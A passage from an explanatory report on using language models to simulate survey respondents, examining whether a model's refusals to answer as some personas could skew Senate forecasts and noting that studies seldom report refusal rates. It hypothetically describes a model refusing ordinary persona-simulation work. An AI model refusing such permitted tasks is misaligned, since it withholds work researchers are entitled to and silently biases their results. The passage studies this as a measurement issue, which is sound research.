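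Refusals could more easily have affected the Senate forecasts, where the simulation leaned 1.9 points further towards the Republicans than the polls did. If GPT-6-sol had refused to answer as 5% of the personas, and those personas had favoured the Democrats by a margin 40 points larger than the rest, the refusals would account for the whole difference. There is no sign that this happened, but knowing the refusal rate would settle the question.

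The abstract and introduction of the Senate report do not mention refusals, and neither do the headline findings of Pew's experiment, Verasight's other tests, the digital twin studies or the work of Park and colleagues. This is weak evidence that there were none, because a study can count refusals in an appendix. It does show that studies of accuracy rarely treat refusals as a main result. Sharma and colleagues and Wightman and colleagues, who were interested in how the models behaved, reported refusals in detail.

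The size of a dataset only partly indicates how often the model refused. Verasight's first report had 1,500 simulated respondents for 1,500 real ones, so refusals probably did not eliminate many whole personas. But researchers can also get a complete dataset by asking again after each refusal or filling the gaps in some other way. The probabilities in the Senate test are even harder to interpret. If they were rescaled next-word probabilities, they would hide any refusals. If the model was asked to state percentages, it would have had less reason to refuse.
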